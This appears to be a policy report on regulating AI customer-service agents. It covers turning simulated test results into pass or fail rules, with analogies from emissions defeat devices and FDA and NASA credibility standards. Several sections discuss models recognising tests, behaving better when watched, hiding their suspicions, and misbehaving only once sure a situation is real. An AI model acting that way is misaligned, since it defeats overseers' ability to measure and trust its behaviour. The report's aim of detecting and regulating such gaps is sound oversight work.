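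GPT-6 Astra's result has the opposite problem. The model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less when the tools are real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence. Models also make this claim about real systems, as Mythos 5 did in July. OpenAI found reasoning about simulation in 0.76% of its internal coding traffic. A firm shouldn't be able to dismiss a failure just because the agent wrote that nothing was real.

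### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that performed better in tests than in normal use. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads with measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens that had met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

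Such software was already illegal. A 2007 EU regulation bans *defeat devices*. It defines these as any part of the design that senses temperature, speed or anything else in order to make the pollution controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use. The regulation allows exceptions, for example to protect the engine from sudden damage. The definition doesn't require the car to recognise a test. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to software that ran the controls fully only between 15°C and 33°C, because much of Europe is below 15°C for much of the year.

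The ban had not stopped the cheating, which was discovered because someone measured cars' emissions on the road. From September 2017, the EU therefore required new types of car to pass a road test too. The drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes and is split about equally between town, country and motorway. Under the original rules, normal conditions were 0°C to 30°C and up to 700 metres above sea level. A test could extend to −7°C, 35°C or 1,300 metres, but the tester then divided the measured emissions by 1.6.

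A *conformity factor* set how far the road result could exceed the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre:

| New types of car from | Conformity factor | Most a diesel car could emit on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

The first factor gave manufacturers time to improve their cars. The later ones allow only for the uncertainty of portable measuring equipment.

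Emissions fell sharply. In 2017, Germany's environment agency estimated that diesel cars approved to the latest standard without the road test emitted an average of 507 mg/km in real driving, over six times the limit. Two years later, it estimated about 50 mg/km for cars that had passed the road test. The scandal and the lawsuits that followed probably contributed, but the road test made it much harder to sell a car that was clean only in the laboratory.

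The car regulators banned the harmful response to test conditions, measured cars on the road, and set a numerical limit on the difference between laboratory and road results. They didn't try to make the laboratory indistinguishable from a road. An AI regulator could do much the same, using the retailer's supervised pilot and a sample of conversations after release.

AI models differ from Volkswagen's cars in important ways, though. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's cheating software on purpose, so investigators could look for it in the code. A model may learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can find that rule by reading the model's parameters. A road test also measures emissions, which a car produces on every drive, whereas the retailer's agent might make a wrongful account change once in 12,000 conversations. And no regulator could allow a real-world test in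 which a model might attack strangers' computers.

### Should a test have to be indistinguishable from use?

One proposal would require that a model be unable to tell a test from real use or, less strictly, that it suspect a test equally often in both. If a model recognises nearly every test, nobody can tell whether its good behaviour in them would carry over to real use. Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

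Models sometimes suspect a test even in real use, so it is more reasonable to require that they do so at the same rate in the test environment than to require that they never do. Matching the rates is also achievable for some purposes, since models suspected a test in OpenAI's replayed chats about as often as in real ones.

The main objection is that a dangerous opportunity itself suggests a test. An agent rarely finds an unguarded password that opens every account, so it has good reason to be suspicious when it does. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* offers a partial answer. If the same kind of task also arises in real use, it should raise the same suspicion there, and the test may still predict the agent's behaviour. For example, the retailer's agent might be unable to distinguish a real fraudster with a stolen identity document from a tester playing one. This answer doesn't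 help with situations that have never occurred outside a test, because nobody can check whether the suspicion would be the same.

Another objection is that nobody can validate a measure of awareness without real conversations to compare with. Li and colleagues had to assemble their real conversations from public sources, which probably don't match any company's actual traffic. Developers have this data, and a regulator could require them to let an assessor use it. But a new model has no real conversations before release, so the first comparison has to use an older model's.

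Vishwarupe and colleagues add that someone has to decide what counts as deployment. If only the developer decides, and the regulator sees only the test results, the developer can choose the comparison that suits it. The retailer, for example, could leave out its angriest customers. The regulator or an independent assessor should therefore be able to challenge the developer's choice.

A third objection is that the requirement targets the wrong ability. A model that wanted to misbehave only when it was safe would need to know that a situation was real, and recognising most tests wouldn't be enough. Suppose half of the retailer's test conversations are obviously artificial and the other half are identical to real ones. The AUROC is 0.75, which looks bad. But unless the realistic tests were extremely rare, the model would always risk being caught if it misbehaved, because it could never be sure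 that a real-looking conversation wasn't a test.

Now suppose all the test conversations look real, but 10% of real ones contain something no test can imitate, such as a confirmation from a bank. The AUROC is only 0.55, barely better than guessing. Yet an agent could behave perfectly in every test and misbehave whenever it saw the confirmation. If a rule set a maximum AUROC, this second set of tests would be more likely to pass than the first, although it is more dangerous.

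This objection is convincing for a model that strategically hides its intentions, but weaker for ordinary changes in behaviour. If an agent is a little more careful whenever a conversation resembles a test, its behaviour doesn't depend on proof that a customer is real, so the average resemblance between tests and use matters a great deal. The retailer should deal with both problems by removing obvious signs of a test and looking for signs of real use that its tests lack.

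### What a clause on test awareness could demand

A regulator could reasonably require the retailer to measure the agent's test awareness with the same questions in its tests and in a sample of real conversations. The retailer would include every attempt its test program abandoned. An assessor would need to see the agent's reasoning, since a low rate of awareness is uninformative without it.

The firm should also report results separately for conversations in which the agent did and did not show signs of knowing it was being tested. Suppose the agent mentions a test in 2,000 of 10,000 test conversations. It skips the identity check in 1% of those 2,000 and in 4% of the other 8,000, which is 3.4% overall. If real customers hardly ever make the agent suspicious, 4% is a better forecast than 3.4%. It could still be too low, because the agent may have recognised some tests without mentioning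 them. The two groups of conversations may also differ in other ways, so the firm should repeat some conversations with an obvious clue to the test added or removed and see whether the rate changes.

The law on defeat devices suggests also forbidding firms to train or instruct their agents to behave better in conditions typical of tests than in normal use. Like the car rule, this ban should cover any condition the agent responds to, such as a style of writing, and not only explicit recognition of a test. An assessor could check the instructions and training data for deliberate violations. Accidental ones would appear only as a difference in behaviour, so the firm would also have to compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use after release and correct any large difference.

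The clause shouldn't limit how often the agent mentions a test. The easiest way to meet such a limit would be to train the agent to stop mentioning tests, which could leave its behaviour otherwise unchanged and destroy useful evidence. For the same reason, the regulator should forbid firms from training agents to hide their suspicions.

A clause also could not demand proof that an agent is unaware of being tested, since each available measure can miss awareness. It could not require every dangerous test to look like ordinary use either. If the firm can't show how awareness affects a behaviour, it should claim less. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let it report what the agent did under test conditions, but not present the result as the rate to expect in deployment. The retailer could then state that its agent resisted 3,000 simulated fraudsters, but it would need evidence from real use before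 claiming that fraud succeeds in fewer than one attempt in 1,000.

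## How can a measured gap be turned into a pass or fail rule?

The retailer can now give its regulator a failure rate from its tests and an estimate of how far the rate in real use might differ. To grant or refuse permission, the regulator also has to decide how much error it can tolerate. Regulators of medical products start with the decision being made, and require better evidence for a model the more that decision relies on it and the more harm a mistake could do.

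### How strict should the rule be?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts some simulations as evidence about medical devices. Its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

The manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer. In a January 2024 webinar on the guidance, FDA staff said that "is the device safe" is too broad. Whether an implant will crack under the worst load it is likely to meet is specific enough. The manufacturer then describes the *context of use*, meaning what the simulation will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. Finally, it rates two things:

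- *Model influence* is how much the decision depends on the simulation. It is high if there is no other evidence.
- *Decision consequence* is how much harm a wrong decision could do, and how likely that harm is.

Together they give the *model risk*, which determines how rigorous each part of the evidence should be. The manufacturer might compare the simulation with one physical sample if the risk is low, but might need enough samples for a statistical analysis if it is high. The FDA recommends that manufacturers show it this plan before doing the work. The agency sets no fixed level of credibility for any type of application, and its guidance excludes models that rely purely on machine learning. The guidance would therefore not cover a language model playing a customer, but the retailer's regulator could still use the method.

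Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, apply V&V 40 to a simulation of a titanium plate that surgeons screw onto a broken rib. They consider two uses of the simulation. In the first, a manufacturer relies on the simulation alone to add 10-hole and 12-hole versions of its 8-hole plate. In the second, it wants to add curved plates and uses both the simulation and laboratory bending tests on real curved plates.

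A broken plate could require another operation, so Park and Lee rate the consequence as medium for both jobs. The simulation's influence is high in the first job and medium in the second. Using V&V 40's grades, they require simulated results to be within 5% of real ones for the first job and within 10% for the second.

They then bent four real 8-hole plates. The simulated plate was 2.2% too stiff, and the force needed to bend it by 10 mm was 4.8% too low. All five simulated results they compared were within 5% of the measured values. For the curved plates, the errors reached 7%. Errors of that size were acceptable for supporting evidence, but would have been too large if the simulation had been the only evidence.

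Park and Lee did not bend a 10-hole or 12-hole plate. The simulation predicted that the extra holes would change the results by less than 0.2%, but they concede that a regulator would need physical tests before relying on that prediction. The simulation had met the 5% target only for the plate they had tested.

For the retailer, the question is whether its agent, working without a clerk, will make fewer than 10 wrongful account changes per 100,000 conversations. The simulation's influence is high if it is the regulator's only evidence, and lower if the regulator also has results from a large supervised pilot.

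### Credibility rules for AI and spacecraft

The FDA has proposed a similar method for AI models that produce evidence about drugs. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is still a draft, as Drug Discovery News notes, and its recommendations would not be binding. The first three of the method's seven steps are the same as for devices. In the other four, the firm plans its tests, runs them, documents the results and judges whether they are adequate.

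In one of the FDA's examples, an AI model alone decides which people in a drug trial can go home after a dose that might cause a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In another, an AI model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. The consequence is still high, but the influence is low, so the model risk is medium.

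Under the draft, a firm whose evidence falls short can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls against harm, change its modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use. The retailer could, for example, let its agent issue small refunds alone and keep the clerk for account changes. The FDA also wants firms to test the person and the model together if they will work together, so a retailer that kept its clerk would have to measure how many mistakes got past both.

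In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper bases risk on how autonomously the software acts and what could happen if someone relies on a wrong output. Another law firm, Katten, says the proposed assessment is modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

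NASA's standard for simulations, NASA-STD-7009, grades evidence from 0 (insufficient) to 4. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, level 4 for validation means that all the simulation's outputs compare well with data from the real system across its full operating range. The project team defines the acceptance criteria, but a NASA technical authority must approve them. A NASA handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

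These methods help a regulator decide how strict to be, but none gives a tolerance for the retailer's agent. The regulator can work one out from its own limit.

### A rule for the retailer

The retailer found 8 wrongful changes in 200,000 simulated conversations. Assume for now that the mix of cases in the test matches deployment, so the result needs no reweighting. Let *U* be the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate in the test, and let *F* be the largest error factor the regulator considers plausible. The agent passes if:

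*U* × *F* ≤ 10 per 100,000

For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives *U*. If the test environment produced 14.4 wrongful changes on average, the firm would have only a 5% chance of seeing 8 or fewer, so *U* is 14.4/200,000, or 7.2 per 100,000. The top of the earlier interval was slightly higher, at 7.9 per 100,000, because that interval left only a 2.5% chance on that side.

With *U* at 7.2, the agent passes only if *F* is at most 10/7.2 = 1.39. In OpenAI's replays of recent conversations, the average error factor was 1.75. If *F* is 1.75, *U* × *F* is 12.6, which exceeds the limit of 10, so the agent fails.

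The retailer can lower *U* by running more tests. This table assumes that it keeps finding 4 wrongful changes per 100,000 conversations:

| Test conversations | Wrongful changes | *U*, per 100,000 | Largest *F* that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 8 | 7.2 | 1.39 |
| 600,000 | 24 | 5.6 | 1.78 |
| 2 million | 80 | 4.8 | 2.08 |
| 20 million | 800 | 4.2 | 2.36 |

With 600,000 conversations, the product is 5.6 × 1.75 = 9.8, so the agent passes. But if the true rate in the test environment is exactly 4 per 100,000, the firm has only a 55% chance of finding 24 or fewer wrongful changes. For an 80% chance of passing, it would need about 1.1 million conversations.

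*U* never falls below 4 per 100,000, so if *F* is 2.5 or more, no amount of testing is enough for this agent to pass. The first 400,000 extra conversations raise the tolerable error factor by 0.39, and the next 19.4 million by only 0.58. Beyond that point, the firm needs a safer agent or a more faithful test environment, which would justify a smaller *F*. A new version of the agent that made no wrongful changes in 75,000 conversations would pass even with *F* at 2.5, because *U* would be 4 per 100,000 by the rule of three.

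The assumed mix of conversations matters a great deal. If real conversations are split evenly between routine requests and disputed refunds, the expected rate is 8.1 per 100,000, as calculated earlier. Even unlimited testing would then allow an error factor of only 1.2.

### Choosing the error factor

An average such as 1.75 is too lenient for a safety rule, because many forecasts will be worse than average. The regulator should choose a factor that the firm's forecast errors have rarely exceeded.

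Suppose the retailer has made 19 forecasts, and in the worst underestimate the real rate was 1.6 times the predicted rate. If the next forecast is of the same kind, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the worst underestimate, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that the next real rate will be more than 1.6 times the predicted one. With only five past forecasts, the chance of exceeding the previous worst is 1 in 6.

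*U* and *F* then each have about a 5% chance of being too low, so the regulator can be about 90% confident in the rule. To be 95% confident, it could allow each a 2.5% chance, which would take 39 past forecasts instead of 19.

A new applicant has no record, so the regulator could give it a cautious default factor, such as 3, and lower the factor if the applicant provides evidence. With a factor of 3, an agent would pass after 90,000 test conversations without a wrongful change. A small firm with a very safe agent might find running those tests cheaper than building a better simulator.

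### Proving that the gap is small

A firm with a short record can also estimate the error factor from its supervised pilot. Wrongful changes are too rare to use for this estimate, so suppose the retailer compares how often its agent skips the identity check. The agent skips it in 200 of 10,000 simulated conversations (2.0%) and 14 of 500 pilot conversations (2.8%).

A standard significance test gives a *p*-value of about 0.2, so the retailer could truthfully report that it found no significant difference. But the pilot rate is 1.4 times the simulated one, with a 90% interval of 0.9 to 2.2, so the pilot was too small to rule out that the agent skips the check twice as often with real customers.

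An *equivalence test*, described earlier for comparing inputs, puts the burden of proof on the applicant instead. If the margin is a factor of 1.5, the applicant must show that the true ratio is between 1/1.5 and 1.5. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of that range, which is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval falls within it. Generic drug regulators commonly require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's to fall between 80% and 125%.

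Suppose the retailer extends its pilot to 10,000 conversations and finds 250 skipped checks. With *a* skipped checks in *m* pilot conversations and *b* in *n* simulated ones, the approximate 90% interval is:

ln(ratio) ± 1.645 × √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*)

With the larger pilot, the ratio is 1.25 and the square root is 0.094, which gives an interval from 1.07 to 1.46. The difference is now statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), but the retailer passes the equivalence test because the gap, though real, is small enough to tolerate.

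Park and Lee also required each error to be no larger than the uncertainty of the comparison. The force at 10 mm was within 5% of the real value but failed this check because its error was 2.2 times the uncertainty. A laboratory with less precise instruments would have had more uncertainty and might have passed. Park and Lee also required errors below 5%, which prevents a large error from passing just because the measurements are imprecise.

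The margin should depend on the decision the test informs. With 600,000 test conversations, the retailer can tolerate an error factor of 1.78, so an interval with an upper end of 1.46 passes. With 200,000, it can tolerate only 1.39, so the same interval would fail. Only the upper end matters here, because a simulation that exaggerates the agent's mistakes doesn't endanger customers.

The retailer would also need a reason to treat skipped checks as a guide to wrongful changes, such as evidence that nearly all past wrongful changes followed a skipped check. To show directly that wrongful changes are less than 1.5 times as common in the pilot as in the simulation, it would need about 1.9 million conversations in each setting for an 80% chance of success, even if the simulation reproduced the pilot's true rate exactly. A pilot that large would measure the rate without the simulation.

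### Fixed numbers, arguments or forecasts

The regulator could write this rule in three ways. It could set the same numbers for every firm, as aviation regulators do with flight simulator tolerances. It could let each firm argue for its own error factor in a safety case. Or it could let each firm forecast its real failure rate, and penalise firms whose forecasts prove too low.

| | Fixed numbers | Reviewed argument | Forecast with penalties |
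|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Firm tunes its test to the number | Firm selects favourable evidence | Firm overlooks failures after release |
| Cost | High to set, low to apply | High for every application | Low before release, high afterwards |
| Speed of change | Slow, because the rule must change | Fast | Fast |
| Small applicants | Know the target, but may not afford the tests | Need specialist staff | May be unable to pay, or have too few users to check |

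Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that precise rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. This favours fixed numerical limits for customer-service agents, since a regulator might see hundreds of them. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) finds a stronger case for relying on firms' own plans where firms differ greatly and the regulator can't easily measure results. An agent for an unusual scientific task would fit those conditions better than a customer-service agent.

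Safety cases have a poor record when the people writing them already believe the system is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011) argues that the format encourages this mistake because it requires people to look for evidence of safety. A regulator that uses safety cases should therefore pay someone to argue that the system is unsafe.

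Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, economists at the US Federal Reserve, proposed a version of the third approach for banks in 1995. A bank would state the most it expected to lose over a period, hold enough capital to cover that loss, and pay a penalty if it lost more. The supervisor wouldn't have to understand the bank's model. Under the same rule, the retailer would be refused permission if it forecast a rate above 10, and would pay a penalty later if its forecast proved too low. It would therefore have a reason to be honest about how good its simulator was.

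Banking regulators didn't adopt the proposal. Any such penalty is a weak deterrent for a firm close to bankruptcy, which has little to lose. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) makes the same point about lawsuits, which deter poorly when a firm can't pay for the harm it might cause.

Small firms also produce too little data to check their forecasts. A shop that handles 50,000 conversations a year and forecasts 4 wrongful changes per 100,000 would expect two a year. Six or more would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. But if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, the shop would have only a 38% chance of seeing six or more in a year.

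A combination would work best in the retailer's case. The regulator would set the limit on harm and the required confidence, because those are choices about how much risk the public should bear. The firm would argue for its own error factor, since it knows its simulator best. If its real rate then turned out to be 2.2 times the forecast, its next application would have to use a factor of at least 2.2, a penalty that would affect even a firm that couldn't pay a fine.

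### When applicants tune the test

Any of these rules gives a firm a reason to adjust its test environment until it passes. Suppose the retailer tries 20 versions of its simulated customers, none of them good enough, and each has a 5% chance of passing the equivalence test by luck. If the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The firm could submit a passing version without disclosing the other 19.

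The FDA distinguishes calibration, which adjusts a model to fit data, from validation, which tests it on data the developer didn't use to build it. For AI models, the agency's draft guidance on drugs asks firms to explain how they kept the two sets of data separate, for example by testing on data from another hospital system. The retailer could tune its simulated customers on January's pilot conversations, freeze them, and run the equivalence test on February's. It should register the frozen version before the test and report every attempt.

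This protects the comparison but doesn't guard against an agent trained on the firm's own scenarios. The secret scenarios suggested earlier for severe cases can reveal such training. If the agent skips the identity check in 2% of the firm's conversations and 5% of 1,000 comparable secret ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator should then use the worse figure until the firm can explain the difference.

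Hidden scenarios have drawbacks. A firm that applies repeatedly can learn from each result what the hidden set contains, so the regulator should limit the number of attempts, reveal few details and replace scenarios regularly. The regulator may also write unrealistic scenarios, so a firm that fails because, for example, a simulated bank returned an impossible answer should be able to have an independent assessor review the scenario. If the simulated customers in the regulator's scenarios write in a noticeably different style, the agent may recognise the official test and behave better in it.

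The rule also needs an outcome for missing evidence. If the firm has lost the pilot records, the regulator should use the *abstain* verdict from the smart-home experiments and keep the clerk in place.

### When an approval should lapse

An approval is based on a comparison made at one time with one version of the agent. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA believes tests on past data and fixed benchmarks can establish a baseline for a medical device but aren't designed to predict how it will behave in changing real-world conditions. In September 2025, the agency asked the public what should trigger a reassessment of AI devices, according to Mondaq. Four events should trigger a reassessment of the retailer's agent.

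The first is a new version of the language model. The retailer may rent its model from another company, which could change it without notice. Katten notes that, under the FDA's August paper, manufacturers might have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. The retailer's contract should therefore fix the version or require notice of any change.

New tools or permissions should also end the approval for whatever they affect. If the agent gains the power to close accounts, the old tests contain no evidence about how it will use that power. The approval for refunds can continue if the retailer shows that the new tool doesn't change how the agent handles refunds.

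A change in the mix of users is easier to quantify. The earlier reweighting gave a limit of 64% for the share of disputed refunds, but it did not allow for an error factor. With *F* at 1.75, the limit falls to 32%, compared with a share of 20% in the test. The limit should be lower still, because this calculation ignores the uncertainty in the measured failure rates.

The fourth event is a missed forecast. In the first 500,000 conversations after release, the retailer should see about 20 wrongful changes if its forecast of 4 per 100,000 is right, 35 if it is wrong by a factor of 1.75, and 50 if the real rate is at the limit. Like the Basel zones, the rule could have three levels:

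- With fewer than 35, the approval continues.
- With 35 to 49, clerks again approve account changes while the firm finds out why the forecast was wrong.
- With 50 or more, the approval lapses.

The chance of reaching 35 is 0.15% if the forecast is right and about 99% if the real rate is at the limit. But at 20 million conversations a year, the firm would handle 500,000 in nine days, and customers might take longer than that to notice a wrongful change. Staff would therefore have to review a sample of changes as they happen, and a staged release would give them more time.

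If every update ended an approval, the retailer might put off fixing a security flaw to avoid applying again. Since the end of 2022, US medical device law has offered a way around this by letting the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. Its draft guidance on drugs similarly lets firms agree in advance which changes to an AI model they can make before notifying the agency.

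The retailer's plan might cover security updates to the model and new wording in the agent's instructions, but it would not cover new permissions. For each covered change, the firm would rerun the simulation, repeat the equivalence test under a clerk's supervision, and keep the old version if the new one failed.

The plan should compare every update with the regulator's limit, not only with the previous version. If the rule allowed each monthly update to have a failure rate up to 5% higher than the one before, the failure rate could rise by 80% in a year without any update breaking the rule.

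If the agent's approval lapses, the retailer could return it to the supervised pilot instead of switching it off, and collect the real conversations needed for the next application.
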